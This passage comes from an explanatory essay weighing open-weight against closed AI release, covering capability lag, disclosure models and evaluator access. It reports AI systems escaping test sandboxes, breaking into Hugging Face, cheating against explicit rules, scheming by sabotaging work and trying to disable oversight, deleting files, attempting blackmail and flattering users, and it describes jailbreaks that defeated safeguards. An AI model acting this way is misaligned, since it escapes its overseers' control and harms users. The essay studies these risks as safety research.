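The research group Epoch AI instead averages the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test favors open-weight models, because Epoch re-estimated the scores many times and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the estimates. If the open model must have the higher score, the average rises to six months.

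Other estimates cover particular skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI compare hacking skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 as comparable to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Closed models' lead |
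|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability since 2023 | 3 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | General capability | About 12 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subject areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability in 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2's general capability | About 6 months |
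| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 3 months (2 at release) |

Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by 3 months, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 12 months. Both figures rest on Epoch's index, so much of the difference probably comes from method. An older Epoch analysis, quoted in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, also found a lag of about a year, with estimates from 5 to 22 months.

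The real lead may be longer than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, although badly configured hosting can make open-weight models look worse on private tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On a public test of fixing software bugs, the model scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. The two tests measure different skills, which may explain some of the wider gap. Poor hosting can't explain it, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked the setup against Z.ai's published results.

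All these figures measure models' capabilities, not their misbehavior. Closed models' lead reveals flaws early only if those flaws come with greater capability. A model can flatter people without being at the frontier, and R1's insecure code had nothing to do with outperforming closed models.

### Do different companies' models have the same flaws?

A warning about one company's model is useful to another company only if their models are likely to share the flaw. Sharing is most plausible when the flaw comes from a common training method. Developers reward models for getting the right answer, so a model from any of them may learn to get it by cheating.

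The security company Irregular told GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, not to output code it remembered from training. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to find the answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorized code, but in tests where no rule forbade it. There is therefore stronger evidence that open and closed models both rely on memorized code than that both break rules, though OpenAI's long-running model also got around its restrictions to finish a task.

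*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a December 2024 paper quoted in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, provides stronger evidence. The paper describes tests in six situations that gave models a reason to deceive. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all schemed in at least some of them, and so did Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Some models slipped subtle mistakes into their work or tried to disable the systems overseeing them. The situations were artificial, but the four companies' models behaved in much the same way. However, Meta had published Llama's weights that July, about five months before the findings about the closed models came out.

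Different companies' models may also share flaws because they train on much of the same text. *The Open-Weight Problem* summarizes a study in which extra training documents about misaligned AI made models misbehave more, while documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment from 45% to 9%. If ordinary web text has a similar effect, it would influence both open and closed models. The same remedy might work for both, since most of the benefit came from adding the documents about well-behaved AI in the last 10% of training.

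A more direct route is distillation, training one model on another's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They haven't proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If they are right, GLM-5.2 could have picked up some of the closed models' flaws along with their skills, as a small Llama model seems to have done with R1's political biases.

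Some flaws, however, are specific to one training run. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for one personality, and no other developer had reason to expect the same habit. Other companies could still learn that a habit rewarded in one style of answer can spread to the rest, but they would have to look for their own version of the problem.

### Does the warning arrive in time?

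Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a good example of how closed models are supposed to reveal flaws before open models catch up. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it disclosed that the model had escaped from a sealed test environment and connected to the internet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to the model. The public therefore learned about the behaviour months before an open-weight model had comparable hacking skills.

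Yet in May, OpenAI's agents also reached the internet during training, and in July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI is one of the richest AI companies and was building similar models, so it was in a better position than almost anyone to act on Anthropic's disclosure. This suggests that smaller open-weight developers may also fail to prevent problems that closed labs have already disclosed.

Even when everybody pays attention, a warning can come too late. To prevent a flawed release, somebody has to find the flaw in the closed model and publish it, and the open-weight developer has to respond, before the closed model's lead runs out. Suppose finding the flaw takes 40 days and publishing it takes 10 (both numbers are invented). With the 64-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot would have had two weeks to test its own model and fix it. If the closed developer needed four months, as OpenAI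 did to trace the goblins, the weights would already have been public for weeks. A late warning still helps people using the open-weight model decide what to test for, but by then they are already exposed to the flaw.

Companies can lengthen their lead over open models by keeping their best models private. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. Most estimates in the table leave out models that nobody outside the company can test, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

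But a company's private lead over open models only helps outsiders if the company reports the flaws it finds. In early 2025, according to *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, Anthropic's safety policy probably made the strongest disclosure promises of any company, and even these covered only deployed models, not those in development. A private model also has fewer users, so flaws that take millions of conversations to notice may go unseen until general release, when much of the lead has gone.

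A published warning may not persuade anyone either. The essay quotes Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, who doubted in August 2024 that evidence of serious misalignment would get companies to slow down or withdraw a model. He argued that experts hadn't even agreed on what was in a proposed California AI law, and that evidence about a model's intentions would be much more confusing.

### What open-weight developers have done

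In August 2026, Z.ai responded to concerns about GLM-5.3's hacking skills by holding back the weights and giving selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

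The two-week delay left time for some testing but apparently not for strong safeguards. In simulated tests described in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so they have an interest in this result. The delay was also a response to misuse. At the end of October, about two months after the weights were released, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had broken its testers' rules.

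Warning time is more useful against hacking than against misalignment. The organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The software's owners could start fixing these regardless of what Z.ai decided. A hospital can't patch its software against a model that overstates what it has done, but it could write a test for this and run it on any open-weight model it plans to use. To write that test, it would need to know exactly what the closed developer had seen.

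Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers some closed models but no open ones yet.

Companies sometimes change course without being forced. The 2025 essay described Meta as so committed to open release that no evidence seemed likely to stop it. But in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's data, Meta released Muse Spark only through an API, possibly for commercial reasons. The essay's larger point still holds, because even one capable developer that keeps publishing weights makes the others' restraint much less useful.

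Stopping new releases would also not affect models already released, which can still become more capable. A commenter on the essay gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B. When Meta released it in July 2024, nobody outside the leading companies knew how to make it reason at length. By February 2025, anyone could train it to do so cheaply with about 1,000 examples. Similarly, Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved the new model's hacking skills through longer and more varied training. A flaw that comes with greater capability could therefore appear in weights that people downloaded before anyone knew to worry about it.

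### Learning about closed models from open ones

Researchers can also find a flaw in an open-weight model and then look for it in closed ones. Timing matters less in this case because the developer of a closed model can still fix or withdraw it after release.

OpenAI's 2025 challenge brought a flaw to light through an open model, gpt-oss-20b, although o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with the same flaw, was already in use. Presenting an invented policy as the model's own reasoning fooled both models. According to Epoch AI's data, o4-mini was released on 16 April 2025, nearly four months before gpt-oss-20b.

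The researchers who found the trick had gpt-oss-20b's weights, so they could also study its activations to learn why the trick worked. Outsiders couldn't do that with o4-mini, but anyone with API access could try the prompt on it. The trick is a jailbreak, so the immediate danger is misuse, but the underlying confusion about who said what is a flaw in the model. Both models came from OpenAI, so the result is weaker evidence that a flaw found in, say, a Qwen model would also appear in Claude.

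## How have the two sides modelled the choice?

Most formal models of open and closed release describe a contest between attackers and defenders, and compare how much openness helps each of them find weaknesses. Misalignment needs no attacker, because the AI itself does the harm in ordinary use. Removing the attacker changes several of the models' conclusions, sometimes in favour of open release and sometimes against it.

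### When openness helps both sides equally

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared software whose code anyone can read with software whose code the vendor keeps secret. He began with the known result that testers find the most obvious bugs first and the rest take longer and longer to find. After t hours of testing and fixing, software fails at a rate of roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Getting a program to run for 10,000 hours between failures takes about 10,000 hours of testing.

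Suppose that hiding the code makes every bug g times harder to find, for attackers and defenders alike. If g is 7, a bug that used to take ten minutes to find takes over an hour. With the code hidden, defenders find fewer bugs in t hours, so an attacker who could read the code would find one of the remaining bugs at a rate of gK/t. Because the attacker can't read it either, his rate is g times lower, which brings it back down to K/t.

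The equivalence of open and closed systems holds only under ideal conditions. Anderson (2005) recalled in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that some people had misread it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones.

Without an attacker, the two effects no longer cancel. Hiding a model's weights makes a flaw harder for auditors to find, but ordinary users run into it just as often. After the same amount of testing, users would meet flaws g times as often in a closed model (a rate of gK/t) as in an open one (K/t). The AuditBench experiment gives a very rough idea of g. Its AI investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, which needs more control than most APIs allow. If the chance of success were constant throughout each run, the better tool would be about twice as fast, making g about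 2.

The closed developer would then need twice as much testing to catch up. A company with a popular model might manage that easily, since every conversation is a test if somebody notices when it goes wrong. Anderson makes a similar point about commercial software. A vendor may have dozens of paid testers who can read the code, but tens of thousands of volunteers testing an early version will soon contribute more, even if g is 100. However, people who enjoy a model's flattery don't report it the way those volunteers report crashes.

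The formula also assumes that a bug is gone once someone fixes it. With an open-weight model, that is true only for people who switch to the corrected version.

Rare flaws are a problem for both open and closed models. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours, so the system fails about every 1,000 hours. Someone who tests it for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs and leave 99.9% of them in place. In security, this favours the attacker, who needs only one bug. For misalignment, it means that finding flaws one at a time hardly helps, with or without the weights. The developer would have to change the training to remove many flaws at once, which would be difficult for outsiders without the training data.

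### How long to keep a flaw quiet

Someone who discovers a security flaw has to decide when to publish it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this as choosing a protected period in which the vendor can write a patch. If the period is too short, attackers learn of the flaw before a patch exists, but if it is too long, the vendor has little reason to hurry, so the best deadline lies in between. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

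Keeping a flaw secret helps only if attackers don't already know about it, the vendor can patch it before they find it, and users can install the patch before attackers use it to work out what the flaw was. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is making all three conditions less likely to hold.

Secrecy does little good for most misalignment. gpt-oss-20b deleted important files when users gave it a percentage target, whether or not anybody had published the problem, and a warning would have let users change their instructions the same day. The best protected period is therefore close to zero, apart from the time needed to confirm the flaw. There are exceptions, such as the finding that DeepSeek's R1 writes less secure code for certain groups, because publishing it also helps attackers choose whose software to examine.

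A deadline could still push a developer to act. In Anderson's experience, security vendors often kept quiet about bugs until publicity forced them to ship a patch. He once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. But a security vendor has to worry that attackers will use a published flaw against its customers. A developer whose model flatters people may face much less pressure to fix it, or even pressure to keep the model, as OpenAI did when users demanded GPT-4o back.

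Models of disclosure also have to account for the work between a report and a fix. Pesoli and colleagues express the cost of this for software as

cost per accepted fix = (cost of producing reports + checking them + preparing fixes + reviewing and shipping them) / (number of reports × share that are genuine).

AI makes reports easier to produce, but this helps less if a smaller share of them are genuine, and reports of misalignment are likely to take more work to check. The formula only covers the period until the fix is released, which suits a closed model better than an open one.

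### A model that includes the spread of the fix

Landolt and colleagues also include the time users take to install a fix. In their model, a company has a new AI that is good at hacking. It can release the AI to everyone at once, give defenders a head start, or keep it from both sides. Attackers have to find a flaw and write code to exploit it. Defenders have to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, so they are at a disadvantage if both sides get the AI at the same time.

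For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the estimated best head start was 24 weeks, which would lower the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate release to 0.27. These figures are a rough illustration at best, because the attackers' and defenders' success rates came from an AI model role-playing five security experts, and the best head start was only 12 weeks when there was one flaw instead of two.

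Their treatment of patching is more useful here, because users have to replace a misaligned open-weight model in much the same way. They assume that the share of patched machines grows steadily and reaches 100% after nine weeks, based on the software industry's average of 63 days to fix a flaw. But at that steady pace, the average machine waits only about 32 days, half the average in the data. The assumption also means that nobody still has the old version after nine weeks.

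The difference is enough to reverse the result of the earlier worked example, in which the open-weight model had 140 days of exposure, 110 of them from the slow switch, and the closed model had 72. If users switched at a steady rate over nine weeks, the switch would add about 32 days, giving the open-weight model a total of about 62, which is better than the closed model. If the average user took 63 days to switch, the total would be 93, which is worse.

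### Why software may be a poor guide

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against borrowing conclusions from software security. They wrote after OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. OpenAI's critics also drew on that field when they argued that defenders needed the model to prepare.

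Publishing a finding helps attackers less if they could easily have discovered it themselves or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if many people will work on a solution, a good solution exists, and the solution is easy to spread. Software flaws tend to meet the last two conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Misuse of AI is often harder to counter. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will do more harm than good in a significant share of cases.

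Shevlane and Dafoe's main analysis leaves out unsafe defects in the technology itself, but an appendix considers them. In that case, careless users take the place of attackers, and researchers can fix the technology instead of changing the society around it. Their main reason for pessimism is therefore much weaker for misalignment. For example, a developer can retrain a model that deletes files without the public having to change its habits.

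Getting the fix to every user is still a problem. Closed models are like websites, where a company can change the code centrally and every visitor gets the new version. At the other extreme, a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in every affected building. Open-weight models are somewhere in between, since downloading a new one is much easier than changing locks, but each user still has to do it.

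The appendix also suggests delaying publication until researchers have fixed the defect. This is good advice for a known defect, such as a text generator that swears at people. It doesn't help with flaws that nobody has found, and finding those is the main thing open release is supposed to speed up.

### Commey's four policies

Commey has the most complete model of the release decision itself. A company has an AI that is useful for both attack and defence, and there are four things it can do:

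- Controlled access: people can use the AI only through a hosted service or another restricted channel.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the AI straight away, and the public gets the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights: the company publishes the weights immediately, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the company publishes the weights immediately with few safeguards.

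If the company restricts access, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders will look for a substitute, such as a rival's open model or a stolen copy. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate λ, as in the earlier formula for finding flaws, so the probability of having a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so restriction delays defenders longer (about 1.43 years on average) than the adversaries it is meant to stop (about 1.05 years). After a year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance.

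That alone doesn't justify release. Commey compares the policies by their total value to society, or welfare:

W(r) = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r, from t = 0 to infinity.

Here r is the policy, b_r(t) is its benefit at time t, and H_r(t) is the harm. Harm rises as adversaries become more capable relative to defenders, and includes misuse by opportunists who would not have looked for a substitute. The discount rate ρ makes later benefits and harms count for less, and I_r is a one-time penalty for irreversible losses.

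In a simplified version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, there can be a threshold above which release is better. Let L be the net loss from releasing the weights if adversaries could never get a substitute, and let G be the most harm that control could prevent by denying them the capability forever. If θ = L/G is between 0 and 1, release beats control when the adversaries' rate is above

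λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

For example, if L is half of G and ρ is Commey's baseline of 0.35 a year, λ* is also 0.35. Release is then better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. If L is greater than G, control is better however quickly they would find one, and if L is negative, release is always better.

Commey also gives a formula for whether a defender-first window achieves anything. Defenders have to put protection in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. If they do so at rate μ and the window lasts for a time τ, the probability of success is

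μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Suppose that defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts a year. The probability is only about 0.11. Even an endless window would raise it to just one in nine, because adversaries usually get there first. With the baseline rates, under which defenders need less than five months on average, it is about 0.72.

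Without adversaries, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−μτ). If μ is now the rate at which early users find a serious flaw, and it equals 0.5 per year, they have a 39% chance of finding the flaw in a one-year window before the public release.

### How much do Commey's results depend on the assumptions?

Under the baseline assumptions, the defender-first window narrowly beats safeguarded open weights. Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of release, and repeated the test with a wider range for each input.

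| Policy | Baseline welfare | Combinations it wins | Combinations it wins with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to try, and none of the ranges comes from data, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7% of combinations and minimally restricted weights 0.5%. With wider ranges, controlled access wins almost as many combinations as safeguarded open weights. Many of the wins are also tiny. Of the 642 combinations that favour the defender-first window, 118 do so by less than 0.01.

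The best window in the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped the window at two years and warns against treating the result as a recommendation. More misuse favours control, which comes out best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Faster adversaries favour release, but the effect is smaller. Control's share falls from 25.3% when adversaries are slowest to 12.9% when they are fastest.

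### Adding discovery and withdrawal

Commey wrote the model for dual-use capabilities, so it has no variable for how long people take to discover a misaligned model or to withdraw it. The benefit b_r includes outsiders' ability to audit a model, along with privacy, competition and several other things. The one-time cost I_r includes the loss of recall, and its baseline value is 0 for controlled access, 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones. Commey lists six quantities that researchers still need to measure, but none is the time it takes to discover a flaw or withdraw a model.

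These omissions matter even within the model, because its ranking is very sensitive to the extra benefits of release. That term includes auditing, and its value is an input to the model. When Commey varied the term from its lowest quarter to its highest, control's share of wins fell from 31.5% to 6.5%, a bigger change than the adversaries' speed made.

One way to add misalignment is to subtract a term vX_r from the welfare of each policy. Here v is the harm done by a year of full use of the flawed version, and X_r is the expected exposure, discounted in the same way as everything else. Suppose that a remedy becomes available at rate d, that users who are willing to switch then do so at rate w, and that a share s never switches. With constant rates, Commey's method for substitute times gives

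X = (1/ρ) × [1 − (1 − s) × d/(d + ρ) × w/(w + ρ)].

The variable d includes discovery, confirmation and decision. How long the remedy takes to reach users depends on w and s. Publishing the weights may raise d, but it also lowers w and raises s.

X is about 200 days for the open model and 67 days for the closed one, if we use Commey's discount rate and treat the invented delays from the earlier worked example as averages. Just over half of the open figure comes from the tenth of users who never switch, because the formula counts their use indefinitely.

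If I_r covered only misalignment, Commey's cost of 0.38 for safeguarded open weights would equal this difference when v is about 1.04, or 1.7 times what the baseline assumes for a year of opportunistic misuse. That value of v seems high for flattery and perhaps low for a model that breaks into other companies' systems. A fixed cost always counts against open release, whereas the difference in X can favour either open or closed release. The closed model would have more exposure than the open one if its developer took more than about 246 days on average to find the flaw and decide on a remedy.

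The formula ignores customers who leave for unrelated reasons, and it treats a hospital and a hobbyist as equally likely never to switch. It also requires an estimate of w. *Real Option AI* (2025), which studies the timing of companies' releases, proposes scoring how reversible a change is from public evidence, such as documented rollback systems and kill switches, or announcements that use words like "reverted" and "restored". That could help compare closed developers, but it would be of little use for copies on other people's machines.

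### What would people use instead?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much risk an open model adds to what was there already, which they call its marginal risk. They set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat and who is behind it.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
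4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Their own preliminary analysis found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, since hackers had long had tools for this, but considerable risk from faked sexual images, because people could adapt open models to depict a particular person. They also warn against assuming that a closed, hosted model is safer without checking how well its safeguards work.

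The framework covers only intentional misuse, but the same comparison is useful for misalignment. Suppose a clinic uses an open-weight model that flatters patients, instead of a closed one that flatters them just as much. At first, open release adds no risk. If the closed developer withdraws its model after three months and the clinic keeps its open copy for two years, the marginal risk is the extra 21 months of flattery. The marginal risk could also be negative, if outsiders find the flaw in the open model and nobody finds it in the closed one.

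This comparison works only for flaws that people already know about. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework doesn't account for "unknown unknowns". That is a serious gap here, because the argument for letting outsiders examine a model is largely that they may find something nobody expected. The framework also doesn't include a way to weigh the benefits of release against the added risk, so it can't be used to decide whether to release a model.

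It is also hard to choose what to compare the model with. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that people need to agree on an alternative before they can interpret marginal risk, and that this is often difficult. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one version of this comparison, in which researchers sometimes say that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes, so Shevlane and Dafoe would have each researcher ask what decision they'd want the whole field to make. A developer deciding whether to release one more flawed model might find the marginal risk tiny, while a regulator setting a rule for all developers would have to count the risk from all their models.

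Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open models can make people less dependent on a few identical systems. Open models may vary more in behaviour because users can customize them, so a single flaw may affect fewer people. But a misalignment flaw that does spread to many customized versions is harder to trace and fix.

### Which parameters do the two sides dispute?

Most people in the public debate don't use equations. Zhang weighs the benefit of more researchers auditing a model against the developer's power to update filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the model down, and says none of these interventions is available once the weights are public. That is too strong, since hosting providers can still use them on their own servers.

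Put in terms of the formula for X, much of the disagreement is about a handful of quantities:

| Quantity | Case for open release | Case for closed deployment |
|---|---|---|
| How fast outsiders find flaws with the weights | Fast, because many people can look | Slow, because few people do |
| How fast the developer finds them | Slow, because it may not want to look | Fast, because it has records of use |
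| How long a remedy takes once somebody knows | Users needn't wait for a reluctant developer | One company can decide for everyone |
| How fast users leave the flawed version | Hosts and most customers will switch | Some copies will stay in use for years |
| What people would use otherwise | A closed model with hidden flaws of its own | A model that its developer can withdraw |
| How much harm the flaw does | Little compared with the benefits of openness | Possibly severe and irreversible |

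The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply showed that the two sides mostly agree on the direction of each effect but disagree about its size.

Commercial interests make some of these quantities hard to estimate from outside. Commey points out that a company with a hosted model profits from restricting access even when the restriction protects nobody. A company that publishes weights may gain customers for its other products while any harm falls on strangers. The same incentives affect d and w, because a closed developer or a hosting provider can lose customers by withdrawing a popular model.

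Some of the disputed quantities affect X much more than others. In the worked example, if the open model's flaw were found on the day of release, X would fall only from 200 days to 184. If the tenth of users who never switch models behaved like everyone else, it would fall to 107. The public argument is mostly about how many people examine open models. On these numbers, the share of users who never replace them matters far more, but nobody has measured it.

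## Can outsiders examine a model fully while the developer can still withdraw it?

So far, outsiders can only partly examine a model that its developer can still withdraw. A developer can let them do much more than chat with the model and still keep the ability to switch it off, and several companies expanded this kind of access in 2026. But the deepest access goes to small groups that the developer has approved. These groups can't order a withdrawal; only the developer or, occasionally, a regulator such as the European Commission can.

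### Hosting a model before publishing its weights

In a staged release, a developer offers a model through a hosted service first and publishes the weights later. During the hosted period, any customer can test the model, and the developer can fix it or decide not to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues favour staged release because developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. Özcan and colleagues would make greater openness depend on evidence of safety.

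Z.ai, for example, offered GLM-5.3 through an API after security partners had tested it and before publishing the weights, according to Tse and colleagues.

If someone finds a flaw during the hosted period, staged release makes it much faster to fix, because one company can replace the model for everyone. Staged release does little to speed up discovery, so the hosted period has to be long enough for people to find the flaw. Z.ai's safety evaluation took two weeks. Of the seven flaws in open-weight models with known dates, outsiders published two or three within 14 days of the model's release and five or six within 60 days. Outsiders took 239 days to report R1's insecure code.

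If people find a flaw at a constant rate, taking m days on average, the hosted period needed to find it with probability q is

τ = m × ln(1/(1 − q)).

Suppose m is 40 days, which is close to the median for those seven flaws. Outsiders would then need about 92 days to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, and confirming it and deciding what to do might take another 10. Few open-weight developers would want to wait that long. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out, and waiting another 102 days would have put it 166 days behind. Customers could have used the hosted version in the meantime, except for those that can't send their data to Moonshot, such as some hospitals.

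The hosted version may also behave better than the weights alone. Kimi K3 attempted blackmail much less often through Moonshot's filtered service than through another host, though the filter wasn't the only difference. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's release method changes. A developer could also let testers use the hosted model without its filters.

Some flaws appear only after people fine-tune a model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer fine-tuning through its API as one stage of the release. The developer would usually want to accept any training data people uploaded, since the aim is to see what they would do with the weights.

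Outsiders with only hosted access can't examine the whole model, and once they have the weights, the developer can't withdraw it. Casper and colleagues describe ways to get around this, such as running part of the model on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server, so that the model would stop working if the developer switched off its part. But the two computers have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model, and a determined user may be able to reconstruct a small hidden part. Another method lets people hold an encrypted copy they can't use without the developer, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has thousands of times as many.

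### Research access to a closed model

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still give researchers some of the tools they would have with open weights, an approach known as structured access. For example, a university group could send a prompt to the developer's server and get back the model's activations along with its answer. The group could also upload examples and have the developer fine-tune a copy of the model on them. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, so the developer could still withdraw both the original model and the fine-tuned copy.

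This kind of access should make misalignment faster to discover and especially to confirm. If a model's answers suggest that it recognizes tests, someone could check its activations for evidence. Prefilling and raw text completion would help too, judging by the AuditBench results.

Solaiman and colleagues note that attackers can use an API to steal information about a model. Detailed outputs such as activations would presumably make this easier, so a company may offer them only to a few organizations it trusts.

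OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access and terms such organizations were getting in November 2025. Some tested early versions of models before release, including versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the models' reasoning. They had to sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications. Sample contract terms treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay the testers and said that payment never depended on the results. Outsiders could therefore find flaws early, but they needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public about flaws in an unreleased model.

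Early in 2026, METR tested for misalignment in AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, which the public couldn't use, including their unedited reasoning. METR said that the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

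A developer could also give approved researchers a copy of the weights. If the researchers use it only for experiments, the copy adds almost nothing to exposure, and the developer could still withdraw the version that the public uses. But the copy could leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

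### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

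Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external evaluators should work inside the company. It argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on things that outsiders can't see in the model, even with its weights, such as whether the company monitors all uses of the model and how staff respond to alerts.

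Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees got company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports.

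Three weeks later, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They show how redaction can limit the evidence an outside reviewer publishes, although they weren't about a flawed model in public use. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence.

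METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see that the evaluators had doubts, but can't check most of the reasons for them.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what OpenAI and the evaluators said about the terms.

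| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Who learns the results |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against OpenAI's intentions during training, testing or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | The public, subject to redaction |
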